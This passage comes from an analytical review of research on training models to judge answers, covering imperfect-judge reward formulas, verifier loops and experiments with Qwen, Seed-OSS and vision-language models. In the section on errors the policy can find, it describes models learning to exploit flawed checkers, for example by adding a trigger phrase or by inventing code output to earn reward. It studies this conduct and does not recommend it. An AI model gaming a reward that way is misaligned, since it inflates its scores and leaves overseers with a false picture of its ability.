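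If the solver's uncertainty starts at 1.0 and the verifier's at 0.6, with $\alpha$ twice $\beta$ and $b = 0$, both fall to 0.2. If the verifier did not improve ($\beta = 0$), the solver's uncertainty would stop falling at 0.6. The verifier's improvement doubles the solver's total gain from 0.4 to 0.8, which is the intended effect of a loop.

But the equations assume that improvement rather than explain it. $U_v$ describes selected answers, so it can improve when the solver does, even if the verdicts become no more accurate. The selection also favours answers the model is least uncertain about, which helps to put the verifier ahead from the start. Strangely, the equations also imply that a worse solver can end up better. If the solver starts at 1.2 instead of 1.0, it ends at 0 instead of 0.2.

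As predicted, the uncertainty of a small model, Phi-4-mini, closely followed exponential curves over ten rounds of training ($R^2$ above 0.9). Its accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. The close fit is fairly weak support for the mechanism, since many processes that level off would fit such a curve.

Feng and colleagues use similar equations for a method in which several models answer in turn. The last answer, written after reading the others, guides the training of all the models. In the equations, this signal keeps getting stronger as long as any solver has some skill. The paper concludes only that the solvers catch up with the signal, but in the equations both rise to perfect accuracy. Average gains in the main experiments were between 2.2 and 4.3 points and tapered off over five passes through the data.

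### The expected reward from an imperfect judge

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict sets the reward instead of filtering the answers. The solver is right with probability $p$ and then earns a reward of 1 with probability $T$. It is wrong with probability $1-p$ and then earns the same reward with probability $F$. Its expected reward is

$$Tp + F(1-p) = F + (T-F)\,p$$

With the first judge from the filtering example, a solver with 30% accuracy gets an average reward of 0.38, and one with 40% accuracy gets 0.44. The 10-point increase in accuracy raises the average reward by 0.06, compared with 0.10 under a perfect judge. If $F$ rises to 0.7, the same increase raises it by only 0.01, and if $F$ equals $T$, the reward doesn't change.

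GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant $F$ drops out and only the difference $T-F$ matters. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that right answers have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by

$$\frac{T-F}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At 30% accuracy this comes to 2.18 with a perfect judge, 1.24 with the first judge, and 0.23 if $F$ is 0.7. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore doesn't rescue a weak signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for reward models in general: if a policy's answers all get similar rewards, learning is slow, however accurately the reward model ranks them.

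In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, wrong answers disappear over training if $T$ is above $F$ and eventually replace the right ones if $T$ is below $F$. If the two are equal, accuracy drifts. As long as $T$ is above $F$, noise in the judge's verdicts slows learning but doesn't change the end point. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when $T-F$ is 0.5 as it would without noise, but their formulas imply a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect judge, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, but if the judge rejects any right answers, it falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then requires ten times as much total training, rather than about three times as much. If the solver never gets a problem right, even a perfect judge can't help it learn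 that problem, because there are no right answers to reward.

Rad and colleagues tested the model on Python programming with artificially corrupted rewards, and learning failed at about the predicted point. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an experiment with real but incomplete unit tests, where $T$ still exceeded $F$. As predicted, training did not amplify wrong answers, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

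The type of error matters as well as the difference $T-F$. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that false positives did more damage than false negatives in the experiments by Rad and colleagues. With $T-F$ at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

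### Errors that the policy can find

$F$ is fixed in these formulas, but it is an average over different kinds of wrong answer, and training changes the mix. Suppose that 30 of every 100 answers are right and that the judge accepts 80% of them. Another 65 are ordinary wrong answers, of which it accepts 14%. The last 5 are also wrong but end in "I have checked this twice", the phrase from the earlier example, and the judge always accepts them. $F$ is still about 20%. But an answer with the phrase earns 1, while a right answer earns 0.8 on average, so training favours the phrase.

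If answers with the phrase increase from 5 to 50 and replace only ordinary wrong answers, the expected reward doubles from 0.38 to 0.77 while accuracy stays at 30%. $F$ rises to 75%, and $T-F$ falls from 0.6 to about 0.05. The policy has gained reward by making more of the errors that the judge misses, and this has removed most of the signal that could have taught it to solve problems.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect under controlled conditions. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a deliberately flawed checker. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, $F$ rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the reward, and learning stalled.

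In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but with "python" the models learned to write code and invent its output. A low $F$ at the start of training gave no protection, because the outcome depended on whether the policy could find the flaw and how much reward it gained by using it.

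$F$ can also rise without training against the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge working without reference answers caught 68% of a weak solver's errors but only 17% of a strong solver's. A fixed judge may therefore become useless as the solver improves. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has yet extended Rad and colleagues' analysis to errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

### Transfer through shared weights

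In all of these theories, the judge affects the solver through its verdicts, which select answers or set rewards. In judge-only training, the verdicts do neither, so the formulas predict no change in $p$ even if $T$ and $F$ improve a great deal. Any improvement in solving has to come through the shared weights, which these theories don't cover. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a judge that learns and proves that such a judge can guide a weak solver to correct reasoning with high probability, but the solver stays fixed.

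Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that learning to judge need not bring any useful ability to solve. They study a reward model that scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing answer $y$ to problem $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Judging and solving are closely connected because the score comes directly from the model's probability of writing the answer.

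Even so, Razin and colleagues show that such a model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of writing a right answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta$ is 2, that factor is about 7.4, so a solver that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance would still have less than one in a hundred million.

They also trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. Given new pairs of routes, the model picked the valid one 99.3% of the time, but it could not write any valid routes itself.

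This proves that transfer can fail, but not that it usually does. The model in this experiment scored answers without first writing any reasoning. Generative judges such as J1 often work out their own solution before they score an answer, which also gives them practice at solving.

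## Language models trained only to judge, then tested on solving

Judge-only training is the most direct test of the shared-weights route, and three studies from 2026 tried it on language models. Solving improved at least a little in some results from each study, but two of the studies reached opposite conclusions about whether judging transfers to solving, mainly because they used different models as the comparison for the judge.

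### Judging alone, on small Qwen models

In *Learning to Self-Verify*, Chen and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge solutions. Both copies went through 1,000 steps of GRPO on the same dataset, with 128 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt.

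At each step of the judging run, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems. Chen and colleagues threw out malformed and overlong solutions, dropped any problem the model got wrong every time, and kept 128 solutions, half of them correct, from a wide range of problems. The balance matters because a judge that sees mostly wrong solutions can earn most of its reward by rejecting everything. The model then wrote eight verdicts on each of the 128 solutions. The judging and solving runs used equal batches, but the judging run did more work per step because it produced 1,024 verdicts as well as 1,024 solutions, while the solving run produced only the solutions.

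| Model | Accuracy, solver-only | Accuracy, judge-only | Tokens per answer, solver-only | Tokens per answer, judge-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. The averages for the 7B model are nearly equal, despite large differences on individual benchmarks. The judge-only copy was ahead on MATH500 (74.7 against 70.9), OlympiadBench (39.8 against 37.8) and AIME 2024 (19.4 against 16.3). It was level on Minerva and well behind on AMC (59.7 against 65.3) and AIME 2025 (11.7 against 18.1). The two AIME sets contain the same type of problem and only 30 problems each, so their opposite results could mean that gaps of several points arise by chance.

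Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge can match learning to solve. But their main results leave out the untrained models, so they don't show how much either kind of training helped. The paper's training curves do show the 1.5B model getting better at solving as it learns to judge, and a separate test of majority voting (taking the most common answer from many attempts) includes the untrained version of that model. It averaged 23.1 over the test's four benchmarks, compared with 23.4 after 1,000 steps of training only to solve and 25.1 after training only to judge.

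The paper gives no such figures for the 3B and 7B models, and solver-only training may have done just as little for them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same 7B model, on a different mathematics dataset, and it barely improved even with accurate rewards. They suspect that reinforcement learning before release had already given these models the easy gains. If so, a judge-only copy that matches the solver-only copy may only be matching a model that has hardly changed.

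The training produced better judges. The 1.5B copy's verdicts on another model's solutions went from 45.6% correct to 62.3%, a gain of almost 17 points, while solving improved by about 2 points. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the gain in solving per point of judging was far below the half point in the earlier example of a loop, and even that loop's gains soon ran out.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better error detection, which lets the model skip pointless checking. But training a model only to solve problems often makes its outputs longer. Without token counts for all the untrained models, it is unclear how much judging shortened the solutions and how much practice at solving lengthened them.

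A test using flawed partial solutions gives more direct evidence that training a model to judge changes how it solves problems. Chen and colleagues collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to 1,545 problems, then used GPT-4.1 to turn them into partial solutions of various lengths and insert mistakes. Each model had to continue from these partial solutions. The judge-only model reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model or the solver-only model, which did only marginally better than the untrained one.

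No separate judge took part in this test, so the model must have noticed the mistakes, or at least worked around them, while solving. But half of the solutions it judged in training were wrong, so the test closely resembles its training. A model could do well on it without making fewer mistakes of its own. Chen and colleagues don't report how the models did when continuing from undamaged openings.

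### Alternating between judging and solving

Chen and colleagues also combined the two tasks in three ways, each with 1,000 steps in total. Mixed training rewards both tasks in every step. A judging-first schedule trains on judging for 400 steps and then on solving for 600. An alternating schedule repeats a cycle of several solving steps followed by a phase of judging the solutions just written.

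| Model | Solver-only | Judge-only | Mixed | Judging first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating between judging and solving beat training only on solving at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and brought the 7B model's AIME 2025 score back up to 17.7. Its advantage over training only on judging was less consistent, at 1.0, −0.1 and 1.9 points across the three sizes. Training on judging first and then on solving did no better than judging throughout, so 600 steps of solving helped about as much as 600 more steps of judging.

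Differences this small may not reappear in a second run. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one of their models twice with different random seeds, and its scores differed by up to 2.1 points on eight of nine benchmarks and by 4.0 on the other. An average over six benchmarks should vary less than a single score, but Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The alternating schedule differs from the loop because the solver never receives the judge's verdicts. A rule-based checker supplies the rewards for solving and the labels for judging throughout, so any benefit has to come through the shared weights. Training only on solving did not reliably make these models better judges.

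### Judging first, on a larger model

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only a fraction of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. They then trained one copy for 250 steps on solving alone, another for 145 steps on judging followed by 105 on solving, and a third on judging alone, apparently for the same 145 steps.

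Duo and colleagues prepared their judging data differently from Chen and colleagues in two ways. First, the fine-tuned model and a different model, MiMo-7B RL, each wrote eight solutions to every problem, and Duo and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Second, they showed the judge only the tidy solution at the end of each output, leaving out the long reasoning before it because they thought it would distract the judge.

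| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects | Tokens, mathematics | Tokens, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.0 | 74.5 | 22,600 | 9,100 |
| Solver-only | 76.1 | 73.7 | 23,400 | 9,800 |
| Judge-only | 75.9 | 77.8 | 22,400 | 8,500 |
| Judging and solving mixed, then solving | 79.7 | 75.0 | 16,400 | 12,400 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8 | 78.1 | 14,800 | 9,100 |

Each score is an average over five benchmarks. The other subjects are science, general knowledge, programming, logic puzzles and following instructions.

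Duo and colleagues conclude that better judging "does not reliably translate into better generation". They base this on a comparison between the judge-only model and the same model after further training on solving, which scored 3.9 points higher in mathematics. The judge-only model itself gained 1.9 points in mathematics over the starting model, almost exactly what solver-only training gained, apparently in fewer steps. Chen and colleagues saw the same near-tie and took it as evidence that learning to judge improves solving. The two papers differ less in their results than in their choice of comparison.

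Outside mathematics, judge-only training did better than solver-only training. It raised scores on all five benchmarks, for example from 80.6 to 85.9 on following instructions and from 57.4 to 61.4 on programming, while solver-only training lowered scores on four. Duo and colleagues call the benefit of judge-only training unstable. One run isn't enough to tell whether they are right, but a gain on every benchmark is hard to attribute to luck on one small test.

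The lengths also look different depending on the comparison. Duo and colleagues say that judging alone makes outputs substantially longer, and in mathematics they were about 50% longer than those of the model that judged first and then solved. But they were no longer than the starting model's. The saving appeared only once the model practised solving after judging. (The paper's headline reduction of 42% against solver-only training is an average of the percentages for each benchmark. The average length itself fell by 37%.)

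Judging seems to have made the later solving practice more productive. Training the judge to solve problems for 105 steps added 3.9 points in mathematics, while 250 steps of solving from the original model added 2.1. Mixing the two tasks in the first stage, instead of keeping them separate, led to the same mathematics score, but scores were 7.5 points lower on programming and 6.0 lower on following instructions.

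Duo and colleagues suggest that judging changes the model's style and that solving practice then turns the new style into more direct reasoning. They measured how predictable text sampled during training was to the starting model. Predictability fell during the judging stage but hardly changed during solver-only training. The change of task alone could explain this, since critiques read differently from solutions. During the later solving stage, words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer, which fits with less backtracking but doesn't show that judging was the cause.

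### A judging warm-up for competitive programming

The largest gain comes from a different model family and subject. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B on competitive programming, where a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test. Before the usual training on solving problems, they trained the model to judge 160,000 candidate programs left over from earlier solver training runs. The judge reasons for about 10,000 tokens on average, tracing the program's execution and looking for inputs that would break it.

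Training mainly taught the model to stop accepting wrong programs. At the start, it accepted about 96% of correct programs, but only 78% of the programs it accepted were correct. By step 420, about 89% of the programs it accepted were correct, and it still accepted a high share of correct programs.

Zhang and colleagues then tested solving on 456 problems from AetherCode, which collects problems from leading programming contests. Judging practice alone raised the success rate on single attempts from about 20% to 26%. When they then trained the model to solve problems, its accuracy reached about 38%, while a model without the judging warm-up levelled off at about 33%. By then, both models were writing around 70,000 tokens per answer. With a higher length limit, the model with the warm-up kept improving.

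Imitation may account for part of the difference between 33% and 38%, because the warm-up included fine-tuning on 2,000 written judgments from a model that had already been through solver training. The rise from 20% to 26% is cleaner evidence because both scores come from the same pipeline after that fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also gave each model up to 256 attempts per problem. The models before and after judging practice both solved between 57% and 59% of the problems at least once, so judging practice had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but had added few new ones. After solving practice, the model solved about 73%. If judging only makes existing abilities more reliable, it can contribute less to a loop as the solver becomes consistent, and new abilities have to come from somewhere else.

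### Would other reinforcement learning have done as much?

After judge training, scores in the training subject rose by about 2 points for the 1.5B Qwen model, 1.9 for the 30B Qwen model and 6 for Seed-OSS. Gains of this size need good controls, because some models get better at mathematics after training that teaches them no mathematics.

| Control | Chen and colleagues | Duo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
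|---|---|---|---|
| Solving score before judge training | Exact scores for 1.5B only | Yes | Yes |
| Solver-only run | Yes, same number of steps | Yes, apparently with more steps than judge-only | Yes, trained until it levelled off |
| Source of the judged solutions | The model itself | The model and MiMo-7B RL | Earlier solver training runs |
| Comparison at equal output length | No | No | Yes |
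| Model from outside the Qwen family | No | No | Yes |
| Judge rewarded at random | No | No | No |
| Repeated runs reported | No | No | No |

The main experiment in *Spurious Rewards* is the best-known example of such unearned gains. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the reward. With accurate rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points. The score also rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a known wrong answer, by 21.4 when they assigned rewards by coin toss, and by 13.8 when they rewarded putting any answer in a box.

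Much of the improvement came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its solutions, without being able to run the code, and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. After training with any of the inaccurate rewards, it wrote code in about 90% of solutions or more. The prompt can also make an untrained model look worse than it is. Adding meaningless Latin filler raised this model's score from 49.4% to 68.8% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

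Random rewards can reinforce a model's good habits, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the cap that GRPO puts on changes in a token's probability. If the cap is 20%, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6% before the incentive stops, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the cap. The cap therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, and training drifts towards what the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues removed the cap, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

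Other researchers dispute this explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that the effect of the cap is too small for the explanation to hold, and evidence that Qwen models had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but its results matter because contamination is less of a concern. Shao and colleagues note that the problems date from after the training data of all their models, which included the Qwen2.5 family. On this benchmark, the judge-only models of Chen and colleagues beat the solver-only ones by half a point at 1.5B but trailed by 1.8 points at 3B and 6.4 at 7B. These results are some evidence against the claim that judging can replace solving practice, though they are noisy.

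Random rewards probably can't account for large gains in the models used for judge-only training. Shao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Qwen models hardly responded to any reward, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports only marginal gains for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But judge-only training raised the Qwen models' scores by only about 2 points, which a small general effect of training could explain.

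The experiments by Yin and colleagues pose a harder problem because they used meaningful rewards for an unrelated task. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, only 4.4% about mathematics or statistics, and used a reward model to score the replies. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training instead on 5,000 mathematics problems with a rule-based checker raised it to 79.8%. Better formatting explains little of the improvement, since the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training and to 19.6% after mathematics training.

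Learning to write better chat replies, like learning to judge, can therefore produce a near-tie with solver-only training. The comparison is limited because this model had no instruction tuning and so had more room to improve. When Yin and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Llama model, chat training added 3.6 points on MATH500 and mathematics training added 3.2. Those gains are smaller, but at least as large as the judge-only gains in the Qwen models.

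Using a model from outside the Qwen family is a useful control, but it does not rule out gains that would occur even with inaccurate rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that inaccurate rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, even though the model never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) improved OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with random rewards, using newly generated arithmetic problems that it can't have memorised.

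In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Merely training in a mathematical setting was enough to help some runs, and prompts for judging mathematics also provide that setting.

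Results also varied widely between runs. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo checkpoint 16 times on the same set of stored answers. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A modest gain in a single run is weak evidence when randomness in training can change the result this much.

The missing control is a second judge trained in the same way, but with each reward decided by a coin toss. If it improved at solving as much as the properly trained judge, learning to judge could not be the reason. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends controls of this kind for reinforcement learning in general. A run with accurate rewards on an unrelated task, like the chat training, would test whether judging has any advantage over other practice.

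### Borrowed solutions and answers cut short

Judging can expose a model to better solutions than its own. GRPO adjusts only the probabilities of tokens that the model writes, so the model doesn't directly imitate the solution it is judging. But a critique may repeat a good method from that solution, and a reward for the correct verdict then reinforces the method. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using only the model's own solutions. Duo and colleagues included solutions from MiMo-7B RL and didn't run a version without them.

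The risk looks greatest for Zhang and colleagues, because their candidate programs came from earlier solver training runs and may have been better than anything the new model could write. But their test with 256 attempts counts against this explanation. If the model had learned many new methods from those programs, it should have solved a noticeably larger share of the problems at least once in those attempts, and it didn't.

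Shorter outputs could also raise accuracy without any improvement in reasoning. Chen and colleagues limited outputs to 10,240 tokens, and an answer that hits the limit usually has no final result to mark. On MATH500, the 7B solver-only model averaged 2,437 tokens and the judge-only model 783. If most of the solver-only answers took about 800 tokens and the others ran to the limit, about 17% of the answers would be incomplete, which could easily account for the judge-only model's 3.8-point lead.

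Truncation can't explain everything, though. The 7B solver-only model wrote its longest answers on the two AIME sets, averaging 7,053 and 6,397 tokens, but it scored lower than the judge-only model on one and higher on the other. Chen and colleagues don't report how many answers were unfinished, which would show how much truncation matters.

Duo and colleagues allowed 65,536 tokens, which leaves more room, although answers to the hardest problems averaged over 34,000 tokens under solver-only training. Their results on HMMT, a mathematics competition, suggest that accuracy did not depend on brevity alone. The judge-only model averaged 17,900 tokens and scored 61.5, while the model that judged first and then solved averaged 20,400 tokens and scored 70.0. Zhang and colleagues have the strongest evidence, because their model with the warm-up was more accurate than the one without it at the same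 length.

### Solving practice inside the judging task

Judges such as J1 get practice at solving because they often work out their own answers. To see how much this could matter, suppose a judge solves each problem from scratch and accepts a solution only if the two answers agree. Let $p$ be its chance of solving the problem, and let half of the solutions be correct, as in the balanced batches that Chen and colleagues used. The judge accepts a correct solution with probability $p$. It rejects a wrong one almost every time, because its own answer seldom matches. Its expected reward is about

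$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

If $p$ rises from 30% to 40%, the judge's expected reward rises from 0.65 to 0.70, while the expected reward of a solver rewarded directly would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. For this kind of judge, training on verdicts is practice at solving, with a signal half as strong. When a model judges its own solutions, it may repeat the same mistake and accept a wrong answer, so solving correctly raises its expected reward by even more.

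This would be an improvement in solving, but not evidence that skill at evaluating answers had carried over. It could also explain why judge-only and solver-only training gave such similar results in mathematics. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Duo and colleagues report how often their judges solved the problem before giving a verdict.

The explanation fits programming less well. Two correct programs can look completely different, so a judge can't check a program by writing its own and comparing the text. The judges that Zhang and colleagues trained had to follow what someone else's program did and find inputs on which it failed. A programmer needs the same skill to catch errors in a draft. The rise from 20% to 26% is therefore the best evidence so far that practice at evaluation itself can help a language model solve problems.

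## Vision-language models trained only to judge

A model that answers questions about images can go wrong by misreading the image or by reasoning badly about what it saw, and practice at judging could help with either problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained a vision-language model only to compare answers and found that it improved on tests ranging from charts to video. Their paper came out in August 2025, before the three language-model studies, and it includes a control that those studies lack. (SPARK-VL can't isolate the effect of judging, because it learns to solve and judge at the same time.)

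### Training on 40,000 comparisons

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used about 40,000 preference pairs. Each item has an image, a question, two answers from different vision-language models, and a label from a person or a GPT model that marks one answer as better or declares a tie. The data originally came with explanations that GPT had written around five criteria. The researchers removed these so that the model would have to find its own reasons instead of copying GPT's. They skipped fine-tuning and went straight to GRPO, with the reward

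$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

Here $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model reasons inside tags and then puts its verdict in a box. Each is 0 otherwise. A right verdict in the wrong format therefore earns 0.9, and a wrong verdict in the right format earns 0.1.

The headline result is a 5.7% relative gain in the average score across 24 benchmarks, from 54.28 to 57.38, an increase of 3.1 points. Two of the benchmarks test judging, where improvement is no surprise. Without those two, the average rose from about 53.4 to 56.4, which is also a 5.7% gain.

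The judging benchmarks account for more of the overall gain in MiMo-VL, another model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data. The overall averages for the two versions they used rose by 1.3 and 1.7 points, and about two fifths of each rise came from the two judging benchmarks. On the other benchmarks, the average gains were only about 0.9 and 1.1 points.

Wang and colleagues compared the judge-only model with ThinkLite-VL-7B, which has the same Qwen base but was trained to solve 70,000 problems with known answers. ThinkLite-VL-7B averaged 56.7 on the 22 solving benchmarks, against 56.4 for the judge-only model. The judge-only model was behind on image reasoning (45.8 against 46.9) and ahead on video (53.2 against 51.5). Chen and colleagues and Duo and colleagues also found near-ties in mathematics, but the two models in Wang and colleagues' comparison also trained on different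 amounts of data.

### How much came from the answer format

The format reward teaches the model to think before it answers, and that alone could raise scores. To test this, Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained model to put its reasoning in tags and box its answer. They also ran GRPO on the same 40,000 pairs, rewarding format but not the verdict.

| Type of test | Untrained, no thinking prompt | Untrained, thinking prompt | Format-only training | Judge training |
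|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Image reasoning | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Chart understanding | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Video reasoning | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Judging | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |

Judge training raised image reasoning scores by 3.7 points, but format-only training raised them by 1.8, so about half of the gain came without learning to judge. The share is similar for video, but it varies a good deal between benchmarks. On MMMU, which has college-level questions, format-only training accounts for 4.1 of the 4.6 points gained. On MathVision, which has mathematics problems, it accounts for 3.5 of the 8.5 points.

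Perception tests show a different pattern. Asking the model to think first lowered its score slightly, and format-only training didn't reverse the drop. Judge training raised the score to 2.1 points above the original model's, so the model learned more from the verdicts than a habit of thinking before answering.

This is a better control than the language-model studies have, but it probably misses some of what reinforcement learning can do without useful rewards. Once every output follows the format, all the rewards are equal and the model has little more to learn, whereas a judge whose verdicts were rewarded at random would have kept changing. Without that run, some of the remaining gain could still be a general effect of training.

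### Picking one answer out of 128

Wang and colleagues also report an average improvement of 13.8% from selecting among a model's own answers at test time, which they call self-critique. The model writes 128 answers to a question, then judges them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one is left. If it declares a tie, one of the two answers advances at random.

| Method, with the judge-only model's answers | Average on five benchmarks |
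|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.9 |
| Most common of 128 answers | 58.3 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B picks from 128 | 59.4 |
| Judge-only model picks from 128 | 64.0 |
| Perfect judge picks from 128 | 93.9 |

The 13.8% is the average of the relative gains for this model, 16.5%, and for a second model that had also had solver training, 11.1%. The 9-point rise from 54.9 to 64.0 is not evidence that judging improves solving, because the solver is the same in every row. Training did produce a more useful judge, since the answers the trained model picked scored 4.6 points higher than those the untrained model picked. The perfect judge's score does not reliably measure the solver's ability, because many of the questions are multiple-choice and 128 attempts will often include every option at least once.

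### Does judging teach a model to see?

Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to better visual perception. Their training pairs are mostly captions and answers about natural images, and the better answer is often the one that matches the image. If one answer mentions three cups on a table and the other mentions four, the model can earn its reward by counting the cups. Judging answers about images may therefore give the model practice at perceiving them, much as judging mathematical answers can give it practice at solving problems.

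The perception scores generally fit this idea, but they are mixed. Judge training raised the score on Blink, a test of basic visual skills, from 54.2 to 58.3, but lowered it on VLMs Are Blind, a benchmark of simple shapes, from 49.3 to 48.2.

A separate benchmark gives some support. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges agree with people who compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, such as logic or the use of visual evidence. On visual evidence, LLaVA-Critic-R1 agreed with people more often than its base model did, with 57.6% agreement against 51.7% on open-ended questions and 53.1% against 46.9% on reasoning questions. Its agreement on logic fell from 52.3% to 50.0%. Other judges built on Qwen2.5-VL also improved on visual evidence.

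However, LLaVA-Critic-R1 became slightly worse at picking the answer with fewer invented details, which should also depend on seeing the image well. The reasoning half of the benchmark has only about 85 comparisons per criterion, so a 2-point drop there amounts to about two comparisons. These results also measure what the model notices when judging, and it may not notice the same things when solving problems.

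The other base models are harder to square with the perception explanation.

| Base model | Perception, before and after | Image reasoning, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.6 → 60.7 | 42.1 → 45.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, fine-tuned version | 63.6 → 64.1 | 56.7 → 57.6 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reinforcement learning version | 65.1 → 65.2 | 58.7 → 60.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 53.6 → 54.1 | 33.7 → 35.7 |

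Better perception was probably not the main cause of the gains in the three models outside the Qwen family. It should have raised scores on perception tests at least as much as on reasoning tests, but the perception scores barely changed. More than half of Llama's total gain came from two of its 20 benchmarks, MathVision and MMMU, and the format accounted for most of Qwen's gain on MMMU. Wang and colleagues report the format-only control for Qwen alone, so better formatting could explain much of the improvement in the other models.

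Even a clear gain on a visual benchmark would not show what caused it. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) points out that the model may be seeing better, reasoning better about the same visual information, or using that information more while reasoning. Across several training recipes, reinforcement learning consistently increased models' attention to the image as they wrote their reasoning, which could improve their performance without changing how well they see.

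### Finding planted errors in captions

A more direct way to train perception is to reward a model for finding mistakes in descriptions of images. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes detailed captions written by people, averaging 196 words, and uses GPT-4 to change one short phrase in each, for example by turning a low battery level into a high one. The model sees the image and the altered caption and must name the wrong phrase. A program compares its answer with the phrase GPT-4 inserted, so the labels don't depend on anyone's preferences. Accuracy counts for 0.9 of the reward and format for 0.1, as in LLaVA-Critic-R1.

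This task is narrower than most judging because every caption contains exactly one error, so the model never has to decide whether a description is correct. But it still has to check many details against the image, and it gets no reward for solving other problems.

After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on eight general benchmarks rose from 50.6 to 53.0, and the 72B version's rose from 59.8 to 63.2. The share of image captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 28.0% to 25.2% for the 7B model and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the 72B model.

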